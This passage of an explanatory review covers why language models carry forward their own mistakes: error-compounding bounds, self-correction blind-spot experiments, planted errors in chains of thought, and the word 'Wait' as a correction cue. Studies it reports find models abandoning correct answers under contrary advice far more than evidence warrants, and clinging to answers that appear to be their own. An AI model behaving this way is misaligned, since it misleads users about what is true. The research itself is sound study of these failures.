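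Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put a bound on the damage. Let ε be the model's average error per token when it reads human text, and T the number of tokens that it generates. The total error R then lies between two limits:

T × ε ≤ R ≤ T² × ε.

At the lower limit, mistakes have no effect on later tokens, while at the upper limit, each mistake spoils everything after it, so total error grows with the square of the text's length. To see where a real model falls, the researchers had the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, continue 20,000 passages from Wikipedia. Each text had at most 512 tokens, including a 50-token prompt. They measured error as the difference between GPT-2's probabilities and those of a copy they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia.

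They report that the accumulated error grew nearly quadratically, but the figures in their table suggest milder accumulation. When GPT-2 always took the most probable token, its total error was 61% above the lower limit (a graph caption in the paper says over 70%). With ordinary random sampling, it was 39% above. At a length of about 460 tokens, the upper limit would be 460 times the lower one. Errors did build on one another, but a total of 1.6 times the lower limit is much closer to no accumulation than to the worst case.

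Higher temperatures reduced the excess further, to 25%, and reduced repetition. When GPT-2 always produced the most probable token, it fell into a loop, repeating a sentence about a blockade broken on 23 December. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness keeps the model out of contexts like this. In the snowballing experiments, however, a higher temperature hardly changed GPT-4's error rate, which is a reason to doubt that loops and false factorizations have the same cause. Avoiding loops did not make GPT-2 accurate, either. The continuation that Arora and colleagues judged most coherent mentions General Grant's arrest at the "Battle of Camp Amish", which never took place.

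### Finished texts with the corrections removed

Most published writing shows only the final version. A textbook author who notices a false factorization deletes it, so the reader never sees the mistake. Such texts therefore give a model many examples of a claim followed by support for it, and fewer of a claim that the same writer then withdraws. The human ratings used to train chat models could reinforce this pattern if raters prefer a reply that sounds confident to one that starts with "No" and changes its answer halfway through.

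This fits the hypothesis of Zhang and colleagues that models snowball because their training teaches them to continue consistently with their context. The hypothesis does not require the model to give the false claim any credence. The model could assign a high probability to having made a mistake and still be unlikely to write "that was wrong", because writers in its training text seldom do so at that point. If this is the main cause, models should correct themselves much more often after training on examples of correction, or once something gets them to write the first word of a correction.

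The argument is plausible, but so far it rests largely on general observations about how people write and rate text. Researchers have looked for more direct evidence by counting correction phrases in training data and by steering models toward them. Human text contains plenty of corrections, in forum threads, interview transcripts and records of mathematical discussions, so the argument can only be that they are too rare, either overall or in the kind of text a chat reply imitates.

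### Wrong answers that need no earlier mistake

These explanations all start from something the model has already written, but Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose one that starts from the question. They suggest that a question can activate an association that was very common in the training text, and that this association then overrides a detail in the question that points to a different answer.

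In one test, the model reads a paragraph that describes two similar scientists equally well, then a fact that rules one of them out, and has to say which scientist the text is about. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% in the version that depended most on the model's memory. Many of the errors occurred even when the model could correctly answer separate questions about the relevant facts. A second test had 500 questions about everyday choices in which the tempting option was physically or practically impossible. Gemini got 18 wrong and DeepSeek got 182 wrong.

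Their mathematical argument is less persuasive than the tests. It assumes that once the question has named two candidates, nothing else in the question changes how plausible the model finds one relative to the other. Under that assumption, the model favors the more common candidate because the fact that decides between them can have no effect.

The tests show that a model can get a question wrong without having written anything false beforehand, and then pass a check on the underlying facts. Passing a recognition test is therefore not enough to show that an earlier false claim caused a later one. Strong associations could also explain the first error, since the model may link a number's digits to composite numbers it has seen.

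### How errors add up

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used the idea of accumulating errors to argue that language models cannot be made reliable. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes the formula from his slides:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ,

where e is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers and n is the length. With e = 1%, 100 steps are all right 37% of the time. The probability falls below a half after about 70 steps, or after about 700 if e is 0.1%.

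*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun stated the independence assumption on the slide. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), he also called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether training might instead pull the model's answers back toward the truth.

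If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step that follows only correct steps, the chance that all 100 steps are right is 37%, whether or not the model can recover from a mistake. Recovery matters a great deal, however, to whether the final answer is right. The formula counts a reply as a failure if it contains a slip in the third sentence and a correction in the fourth, though most readers would be satisfied with it. The assumption of a constant error rate is also doubtful, because many tokens merely complete a word or phrase, while others, such as an opening "No", determine the rest of the reply.

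A simple model with two states can take recovery into account. After a sound step, the next is wrong with probability e. After a wrong step, the next is also wrong with probability s. In the long run, the share w of wrong steps has to satisfy

w = (1 − w) × e + w × s, which gives w = e / (e + 1 − s).

On average, a run of sound steps lasts 1/e steps and a run of wrong steps lasts 1/(1 − s). In the table, e is 1%, so sound runs average 100 steps.

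| Probability s of staying wrong | Average run of wrong steps | Long-run share of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent errors) | about 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 (no recovery) | endless | 100% |

The rate of first mistakes is the same in every row, but cutting s from 0.99 to 0.9 lowers the share of wrong steps from half to a tenth or less. With s = 0.99, the share also builds up slowly. If the reply starts out correct, the chance that a step is wrong is about 9% ten steps later and 43% a hundred steps later, so the same weakness would do much less harm in a short answer.

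Chakrabarti measured how much more likely an unsupported claim is after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, which is the ratio s/e in this model. The largest value for the Qwen3 models was 1.71. At that ratio, if e were 20%, s would be about 34%, and the overall share of unsupported claims would rise from 20% to only 23%. This average effect is small, but the effect can vary widely from sentence to sentence. After a false denial that a number is prime, for example, s is close to 1.

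Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, develops the idea that error accumulation depends on the task. Each task has a maximum reliability, set by how much the context can reduce uncertainty about the right output. Generating the output token by token lowers this maximum, at a rate that depends on how strongly the tokens are related to one another. By this reasoning, a reply in which one early word determines much of what follows should lose more reliability than a list of unrelated facts. LeCun's formula does not account for this difference because it assumes a fixed error rate per token.

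### Recovering from a bad start

In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019, published 2021), He, Zhang and colleagues tested how often a model gets back on track by changing the text it had to continue. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by either the next part of the real article or text the model had generated itself. The model then continued from there. If exposure bias were serious, the continuation of the real article should be much better, and the gap should widen as the preceding text gets longer.

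Continuations of real text and of the model's own text differed by about 1% or 2% on automatic measures of quality and diversity, and the gap did not grow much as the preceding text went from 20 to 100 tokens. Human raters also found little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated quality at 3.61 after 60 tokens of real text and 3.59 after the model's own text. They rated the model about 3% better at staying consistent with a real article than with its own text, but part of that gap is probably because its own text was lower quality.

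He and colleagues also replaced 30% of the tokens in the preceding text with random ones, which made the continuation about 10% worse. Much of that loss disappeared when they let the model write for a while before they began scoring. After random words such as "Canterbury Oxford flagship looks person", the model wrote a news item about the death of a party official that had recognizable grammar but made little sense as a whole. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts exposure bias.

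Arora and colleagues dispute this conclusion, partly because He and colleagues used an informal definition of exposure bias. Differences between the two experiments could also explain much of the disagreement. He and colleagues trained their model on the same kind of text it had to write. Arora and colleagues compared GPT-2, which was trained on general web text, with a copy trained further on Wikipedia. Some of GPT-2's excess error may come from drifting away from Wikipedia's style, much as Wang and Sennrich's translation model did worse on unfamiliar subjects. Arora and colleagues also measured longer continuations, which give errors more time to build up.

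Neither experiment checked whether the text was true. He and colleagues asked their raters only whether it was grammatical, informative and logical. In one continuation of its own text, the model wrote that Frank Headlam, an officer in Australia's air force, flew Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. The sentence is fluent, and a reader who knew nothing about Headlam might give it a good score.

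A model can therefore recover from scrambled words and still persist in a false claim. Random words have no apparent author, so they give the model little reason to expect any particular claim to follow. A clear false statement gives it reason to expect claims that agree with it, and a model that treats the statement as testimony has no apparent error to recover from.

An experimenter could choose the first word of a model's reply by tossing a coin and tell the model so. If the model snowballs because it treats the word as an informed author's choice, it should then produce fewer false justifications, provided it can use this information. If it snowballs because its training text contains few corrections, it should keep defending the word much as before.

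## Mistakes a model corrects in others but not in itself

Two studies resemble the coin-toss experiment in that they change whose words the model appears to be reading, though neither tells the model that chance picked its words. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's own reply. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, had a model answer a question, then either hid or showed that answer before asking again. In both studies, most models stuck to an answer more firmly when it appeared to be their own.

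### The same mistake in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to notice it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Tsui separated these cases by testing each mistake twice, once as an external error in the user's message and once as an internal error in the model's own turn. In Tsui's example, when the user claims that 1 + 1 is 3, the model explains that the answer is 2. When the model's own turn opens with the same claim, the model ends the turn without correcting it.

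A model that corrects the external error must have the knowledge it needs. The self-correction blind spot is the share of this success that disappears when the same error is internal:

blind spot = 1 − A_int / A_ext,

where A_int and A_ext are the shares of questions on which the model ends up with the right answer despite the internal or the external error. (If a model never succeeds on external errors, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.) Take a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that Tsui had trained further. On one set of word problems, it reached the right answer 55.6% of the time after external errors and 36.3% of the time after internal ones. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347, so it lost about a third of its success. Before the extra training, the same model scored 65.2% and 1.9%, a blind spot of 0.971.

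Because the measure is a ratio, a drop from 2% to 1% gives the same blind spot as a drop from 80% to 40%. A blind spot therefore means little without the two accuracies used to compute it.

Tsui built three sets of questions. The easiest, SCLI5 (for "Self-Correct Like I am 5"), has 286 questions that need no reasoning, such as naming the letter after A or the smaller of two numbers. The planted wrong answer is either off by one or the wrong number of the pair. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 word problems with worked solutions. GPT-4.1 put one mistake into each solution, such as a misread condition or a calculation error, and carried it through to a wrong result.

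PRM800K-SC consists of 448 harder problems with mistakes that a language model actually made. One problem is to count the ways a Senate committee of five Democrats, five Republicans and one Independent can sit around a table if each party sits together. The faulty solution halves the number of ways to order each five-member party, which gives 7,200 instead of 28,800.

The models always chose the most probable token and could write at most 1,024 tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their final answers with the correct ones. Two other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also judged a sample of 238 replies, and all three agreed on 95.0% of them, so the choice of judge probably matters little.

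### How much success disappears

Tsui tested 14 open models that had no reasoning mode or had it switched off. Their blind spot rate averaged 64.5%. The table gives their average accuracy on each set and the results of adding the word "Wait" after an internal error.

| Question set | External error | Internal error | Internal error, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
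| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui describes the blind spot as consistent across model families and sizes. That is roughly true on the two harder sets, but the models differ sharply on the easiest one. Five of the 14 corrected more than 80% of the internal errors, with Llama-4-Scout at 97.6%. Another five corrected less than 14%, and two Qwen3 models corrected about one item in 286. A model that fails to correct "1 + 1 is 3" can hardly lack the arithmetic, so the failures on this set are good evidence that something other than knowledge is missing. The successes show that the failure is not built into every chat model.

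Allowing longer replies did not close the gap. When Tsui raised the limit to 4,096 tokens on the hardest set, DeepSeek-V3 improved from 77.5% to 93.8% on external errors but only from 47.5% to 50.9% on internal ones.

The internal version of the test requires writing the beginning of the model's reply, which most developers of closed models do not let outsiders do. Anthropic allowed it for the two models Tsui tested, and their blind spots averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 had the most trouble with the easiest questions, where it corrected 99.7% of the external errors but 42.7% of the internal ones. On puzzles outside mathematics, four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8%. Qwen3-14B, for example, correctly tracked a series of swapped objects in 99.6% of cases when the faulty solution came from the user, but in 9.6% when it was in the model's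 own turn.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, where negative means that they did better on internal errors than on external ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, recovered from 91.6% of the internal errors in the word problems and 88.9% of the external ones. The Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-14B got the right answer after 11.7% of internal errors with reasoning off and 84.3% with reasoning on. Tsui suggests that such recoveries account for some of the general advantage of reasoning models.

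### What starts a correction

Tsui tested the idea that models seldom retract a claim because their training text contains few corrections, first by counting words such as "Wait", "But", "However", "Hold on" and "Hmm" in collections of example conversations that developers use to turn a base model into a chat model. In the five ordinary collections, the typical example contained none of these words, and 95% contained at most one. In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one collection and 170 in the other.

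These counts somewhat overstate the contrast, because "however" often doesn't mark a correction, and a long chain of thought has more room for any word than a short answer. Still, most ordinary examples have a count of zero, which leaves little doubt that they rarely show a writer changing course.

Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B in two passes over 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. More than 98% of the examples came from fields other than mathematics. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average.

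| Question set | External, before | External, after | Internal, before | Internal, after | Blind spot, before | Blind spot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% | 0.829 | 0.088 |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% | 0.971 | 0.347 |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% | 0.889 | 0.212 |

The model became much better at recovering from its own errors, but it also became worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three sets, which makes the blind spot look smaller than it should. If its accuracy on the user's errors had stayed at 65.2% on the word problems, the blind spot there would have been 0.44 instead of 0.35. Without the drop on the easiest set, the blind spot there would have been 0.22 instead of 0.09.

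Training on correction examples clearly changes the gap. Whether the corrections in them are the active ingredient is less clear, because they also teach the model to write out long reasoning. The few thousand examples had an effect of the same order as a far larger dose. DeepSeek trained two Llama models on about 600,000 reasoning traces, and their blind spots were 84.1% smaller than those of the models they came from. (Fine-tuning on such traces is only one of several ways to train a model to correct itself.)

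Several reasoning models tend to begin their response to an internal error with "Wait", so Tsui placed that word after the planted error and let the ordinary models continue, without any additional training. Their blind spots fell by 89.3% on average, and their accuracy on internal errors rose from 29% to 75%. "But" and "However" worked less well. With "Wait" added, DeepSeek-V3 reached 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models evidently had the knowledge they needed but did not start using it on their own.

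Every question in the benchmark contains an error, however, so a model is always right to doubt the text before it. In 142 of the 286 easiest items, only two answers are possible, so switching to the other one earns a point. In ordinary use, adding "Wait" to every reply would also mean adding it to correct ones. The experiment includes no correct answers, so it gives no estimate of how many of them the model would abandon after "Wait".

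### Making the model's own text look like the user's

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two versions inside the models. At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activation. Tsui recorded the activation at the last token of the error in both versions and averaged the difference over many examples:

d = average of (h_internal − h_external),

where h is the activation. If d captures what changes when an error moves from the user's message to the model's reply, then subtracting a multiple of d while the model processes an internal error should make the model treat the error more as it would treat the user's.

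It did, in part. At three times d, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on internal errors in the word problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size left it at 1.9%, and a change in the direction opposite to d reduced it to zero. The model scored 65.2% on external errors, so the intervention closed a little over a third of the gap. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on internal errors rose from 19.0% to 31.4% at the same strength and to 60.8% at five times d, compared with 89.5% on external errors. Tsui computed d from the word problems alone, but it also helped on the other two sets, except for Qwen2.5-7B on the easiest one, where its gap was already small.

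As the push got stronger, Llama's accuracy on the easiest set rose from 13.6% to 48.6%, then fell to 27.3% at the highest strength. At that strength, the model occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to someone else's message.

The word "Wait" seems to work through a different mechanism. Tsui found that it moved the activations along d by the equivalent of 0.09 times d in Llama and 0.01 times d in Qwen, far too little to explain the improvement. Tsui guesses that models learn before any chat training that a re-examination usually follows such a word. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that the known remedies improve self-correction without a formal account of why writing a token should make its error harder to detect.

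### Hiding a model's first answer

In Tsui's internal version, the model has no natural occasion to reconsider, because it has just finished an answer and a turn usually ends there. Kumaran and colleagues gave their models such an occasion. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, for example 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second message then invited it to give a final answer, with the option to change its original one. The researchers left the first answer in the conversation in half the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

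The second message could also contain advice presented as coming from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or was replaced by "xx". The researchers invented this adviser and set its answers and accuracy to fit each condition. They ran 2,000 questions through all 36 combinations.

Gemma switched answers in 32.5% of trials when it could not see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar finding in people. When Gemma received contrary advice, it switched in 39.2% of trials if its answer was visible and in 85.0% if it was hidden. When its answer was visible, it never switched without contrary advice, although roughly a quarter of its first answers were wrong.

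Some of the switching with a hidden answer happens only because the model samples its tokens at random. The researchers therefore also measured confidence, meaning the probability that the model assigned to its original choice, after adjusting these probabilities to roughly match how often the model was right. Seeing its original answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 0.21, even though it gave no new information about the city. When the answer was hidden and Gemma received no advice, its confidence almost exactly matched the ideal value.

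A model that treated its own guess as evidence would be expected to show this kind of unjustified rise, but the next experiment fits that explanation less well. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. Gemma switched in 31.3% of trials with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it shown. If Gemma treated any answer in the context as evidence, another model's answer should have swayed it too, and perhaps more, since that model might have information Gemma lacks. The result suggests a tendency to stay consistent with its own statements in particular, which a model could learn from writers who rarely take anything back. However, the message also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and Gemma may have discounted the answer for that reason.

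Kumaran and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. One is that Gemma copied its earlier answer without looking at the question again. They asked it to pick the even number out of two and planted the wrong answer as its first reply. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of trials but its own, correct answer in only 8.8%, so it was not just copying. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, on a task it could do perfectly.

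The other explanation is that text in the context outweighs facts that the model has to recall. The test for this used 400 invented cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall anything. Gemma still switched less often when it saw its answer (17.2%) than when it didn't (33.2%). The paper's main text reports no significant difference between this bias and the original one, but a figure caption describes it as significantly smaller.

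The larger Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o also switched less often when they could see their answers, by about 16 percentage points on average. So did o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which switched in 42.6% of trials with a hidden answer and 18.1% with a visible one. So although Tsui's reasoning models had small blind spots, a model that recovers from an error in the middle of its own reasoning may still favor an answer it gave in an earlier turn. The researchers could test o1-preview on only 150 questions per condition, however, and could not measure its confidence. A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), found that the confidence models report in their answers depends more on their commitment to an answer than on whether it is right.

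### Giving way too easily

The same models that clung to an answer nobody had questioned gave it up too readily when someone contradicted it. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63,

so it should keep its answer. Gemma's actual changes in response to contrary advice averaged 2.58 times the size that Bayes' rule prescribes when its answer was hidden. A drop 2.58 times as large would take the model in this example from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch.

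Even when the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss, Gemma with its answer hidden switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. By contrast, its reaction to supporting advice was close to ideal, at 1.1 times the correct size. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B showed the same imbalance.

Seeing their own first answer did little to stop some models from changing it when an adviser disagreed. GPT-4o switched in only 0.7% of trials when it saw its answer and got no advice, but when the adviser disagreed, it switched in 83.8% of trials with the answer visible and 87.9% with it hidden. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made the models too deferential, but they note that a general tendency to please should also have inflated the effect of agreement, which it did not.

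The two biases have opposite effects when someone tries to get a model to correct a snowballed error. Asking the model to think again may achieve nothing while the wrong answer is still in its context. Objecting outright is more likely to work, but it would also make the model abandon many correct answers, so a change of answer under pressure is weak evidence of which answer was right.

### Planted errors and the model's own

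The 64.5% average is for errors inserted into the model's turn. GPT-4.1 wrote the mistakes in the word problems, and a model may react to them differently than to its own. Tsui acknowledges this and treats the figure as a result of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in practice.

Moving an error from the user's message to the model's reply also changes two things at once: who appears to have written the error, and whether the model is opening a new turn or continuing an old one. In a new turn, the model can solve the problem afresh, but when continuing its own reply, it has to reopen an answer that looks complete. Tsui's design cannot separate these influences, so Tsui describes the effect in terms of conversational role rather than authorship. In the experiments with Gemma, the model got a new turn in every condition and still favored its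 own answer, and changing the stated author was enough to remove the effect. Turn position therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the models and tasks differ too much to show how much it contributes.

To study genuine errors, Tsui collected wrong answers that three models had produced themselves, in mathematics and on factual questions. The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because the model left every error uncorrected, so its internal accuracy is zero by definition and the blind spot is always 1. Tsui instead moved each wrong answer into the user's message and counted how often the model then reached the right one. The model did so in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the errors. Without the olympiad-level problems, the figures for one of the two sources rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

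Tsui regards this as a lower limit on the errors that a model could have caught, since a model that fails may have lacked the knowledge or may have had it and not used it. The true figure could be lower, though, because a model that tries a question again will sometimes succeed by luck, and Tsui does not report how often the models got these questions right on a new attempt without seeing the old answer. The samples were also small, with 76 to 274 errors each.

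These percentages seem to conflict sharply with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose models rejected 67% to 94% of their own false claims in a new session. Both studies measure how many of its own errors a model can recognize, but they use very different methods.

Zhang and colleagues extracted one false claim and asked only about that. GPT-4 could reject 13 as a factor of 9677 without knowing whether 9677 is prime. Tsui presented the entire wrong answer and counted a success only if the model ended with the right one. A model that spotted the faulty step but then made another mistake would have failed Tsui's test, though it would have passed a question about that step alone. A habit of answering No could also have inflated the recognition rates of Zhang and colleagues, but it would not help a model solve a mathematical problem.

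The two studies also involved different kinds of errors. GPT-4's errors in the snowballing study came largely from answering too soon. Many of the errors in Tsui's collection were in solutions that the models had already worked out in steps, so the problems were more likely too hard for them. Tsui's three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, are much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the snowballing study.

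The high rates thus apply to errors that someone can reduce to one short question. The false claim in the reply about 9677 was a single multiplication, so it was obvious what to ask, but in the committee problem someone first has to find the line where the solution halves the number of seatings.

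## Early mistakes in a chain of thought

Reasoning before answering, as in the worked solution to the committee problem, lets a model avoid starting with an answer that the rest of the text has to support. But it gives mistakes another way to spread, because each step usually starts from the result of the one before.

### One wrong line

Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils, hands out 50, and divides the rest equally between two classes. The table shows three ways a model might work out each class's share.

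| Line | Correct | Mistake carried to the end | Mistake repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 × 12 = 168 | 14 × 12 = 168 | 14 × 12 = 168 |
| 2 | 168 − 50 = 118 | 168 − 50 = 128 | 168 − 50 = 128 |
| 3 | 118 ÷ 2 = 59 | 128 ÷ 2 = 64 | 128 + 50 = 178, not 168, so 118 are left |
| 4 | | | 118 ÷ 2 = 59 |

When the model carries the mistake to the end, line 2 is the only false calculation. Line 3 is a correct division, so asking about it in a new session would turn up nothing wrong. The answer of 64 is a propagated error, not a snowballed one, because it follows from line 2 but does not support it. A snowballed error could arise if the model then "checked" line 2 by writing that 128 + 50 = 168.

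### Planting a mistake and watching the answer

Researchers usually measure repair by writing a mistake into the chain and letting the model continue. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains averaged only four sentences. A second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the chat model wrote the rest of the chain from there.

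In one question, 30% of a people called the Huhulians own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. The planted sentence changed 24% to 20%, and the model calculated 20% of 30%, which is 6%. Because 6% was not among the options, the model chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues cite this as a case of the model taking the option closest to its result, but the right answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer.

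They measured how often the answer changed on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the positions where the mistake could appear. The result was 0.52 for algebra problems and 0.07 for the easiest science questions. The model needed its reasoning for the algebra, where writing it out raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On the science questions, it scored 96% with or without reasoning.

An answer can stay the same because the model detected the mistake or because it made little use of the chain, so these figures are not recovery rates. Lanham and colleagues wanted to know whether written reasoning explains a model's answers, and they took an unchanged answer as a sign that it does not.

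The same study also compared models of different sizes with a simpler test, which measured how often a model's answer changed when it could reason first instead of answering directly. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the answer depended less on the reasoning as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. A large model may therefore resist a planted error because it could have answered without the chain of thought.

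### Reasoning models that start badly

Reasoning models corrected most short mistakes in their own turn in Tsui's tests, but longer passages of bad reasoning cause them much more trouble.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues supplied the opening of the models' reasoning. They mainly tested five models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its larger model R1. The questions came from mathematics, science and programming. Some openings rambled without content, some solved an unrelated question, some solved a slightly altered version of the right question, and some attempted the right question but reached a wrong answer. The researchers took the wrong answers from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters that often made mistakes.

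Before planting the openings, the researchers showed them to the models and asked whether they were useful for answering the question. The larger models were nearly perfect at spotting an unrelated opening, but all the models were poor at spotting a wrong solution to the right question. They approved correct solutions far more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, so they may just tend to approve.

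When the same openings appeared in the models' own reasoning, accuracy fell for every kind of opening. It had been above 70% for all the models, and the largest drop was 92% of the original value. Since the models could recognize an unrelated opening when asked, a lack of knowledge cannot explain their failure to abandon it. It could explain the failures after wrong solutions, because the models often could not identify those solutions even when asked directly.

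Yang and colleagues read 30 failed replies by the 70-billion-parameter model, each of which began with the first tenth of an unrelated thought. In 28 of them, the model carried on with the unrelated problem. In 29, it re-examined its work at least once, but only checked details of the reasoning it was already following. In 16 of 30 successful replies, the model noticed that it was solving the wrong problem. In nine others, it returned to the original question only when it wrote its answer after the reasoning. The remaining five were right by chance.

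Larger models did worse with these short unrelated openings. The smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times the largest model's, and two other families of reasoning models showed a similar pattern. The smaller models' advantage disappeared when the unrelated opening was a whole chain of thought. Larger models may do worse with short openings because they are better at continuing whatever text they are given, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

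Telling the models in advance to look out for mistakes in their thinking barely changed their accuracy (−5 to +2 percentage points). Ending the planted text with "But wait, let me think again" worked better, adding 15 to 34 points when that text was a wrong solution or a full-length solution to an altered question. Even then, accuracy was at most about half of what the models achieved on their own.

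A similar cue worked much better in Tsui's tests, but Tsui planted only a single wrong answer or a short solution. Yang and colleagues used whole chains of thought that were wrong and ended in a final answer, and many of them claimed that the result had been checked. A model that takes such text at face value will treat the problem as solved and checked, so another "wait" gives it little reason to start again.

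### How much the first step matters

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the first step of the chain, which they defined as everything a model writes before the word "Alternatively", since that word often marks a change of approach. They cut each chain off at that point and made the model answer immediately. When this early answer was wrong, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning was right about 40 percentage points less often after the whole chain.

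That comparison cannot show that the first step caused the failure. A first step with no mistakes can still lead to a wrong early answer because it is unfinished. Hard questions also tend to produce both a bad first step and a wrong final answer. Gaps of 33 to 43 points remained after the questions were sorted into three levels of difficulty, but questions within a level can still differ in difficulty.

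The researchers therefore also changed the first step themselves. They took the summary at the end of a correct solution, deleted the sentences that gave away the answer, and made the model continue from the rest. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. With this altered text, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

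These drops exaggerate the harm, because the unaltered text was most of a correct solution, which helped the models a great deal. Liao and colleagues used a fairer baseline, the question alone, for their benchmark, LaBoR. Each of its 53 competition problems comes with a faulty first step written by the 7-billion-parameter model. Most of the eight open reasoning models they tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points of accuracy when they had to continue from the faulty step. The largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing and had the highest accuracy, 47.2%.

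Each of the 53 problems counts for almost two points, so the losses amount to two to six problems. The original DeepSeek model lost two problems, while two models that other developers had trained further from it lost about five each. Liao and colleagues emphasize that the improved models lost more, but the difference is only about three problems, and the improved models also started with more right answers, so they had more to lose.

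Their choice of problems affects the result in both directions. They kept only faulty steps from which neither the 7-billion-parameter model nor a 14-billion-parameter one recovered, so these errors are unusually hard to recover from. But the same filter favors problems that models get wrong anyway, where a faulty step can't make the outcome worse.

Dropping a bad start takes less compute. Liao and colleagues had a model write 64 openings of 512 tokens each, then completed only the 16 that a separate scoring model rated highest. The most common answer among those 16 was right about as often as the most common answer among 64 full chains, and the method used less than 30% as many tokens.

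### Smaller mistakes and larger models

A single slip is closer to the pencil example than a wholly misguided opening is. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes a test of 100 mathematics problems. For each problem, GPT-4o-mini wrote one step containing one subtle error, such as a flipped sign or a misapplied theorem, and the tested model had to continue as if it had written the step itself.

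*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) compared accuracy on clean chains of thought with accuracy on chains containing a mathematical error. Accuracy dropped by 18% on average, but the drop varied widely between models.

| Model | Drop in accuracy after a mathematical error |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% |
| GPT 5.2 | 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3% |

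Here the larger models clearly resisted better, as Qwen3-235B also did in LaBoR. Yang and colleagues found the opposite for short unrelated openings, so the effect of model size depends on the kind of error. A larger model is better at arithmetic and more likely to detect a calculation that does not fit, but an unrelated opening may contain no bad arithmetic and be wrong only because it belongs to another question.

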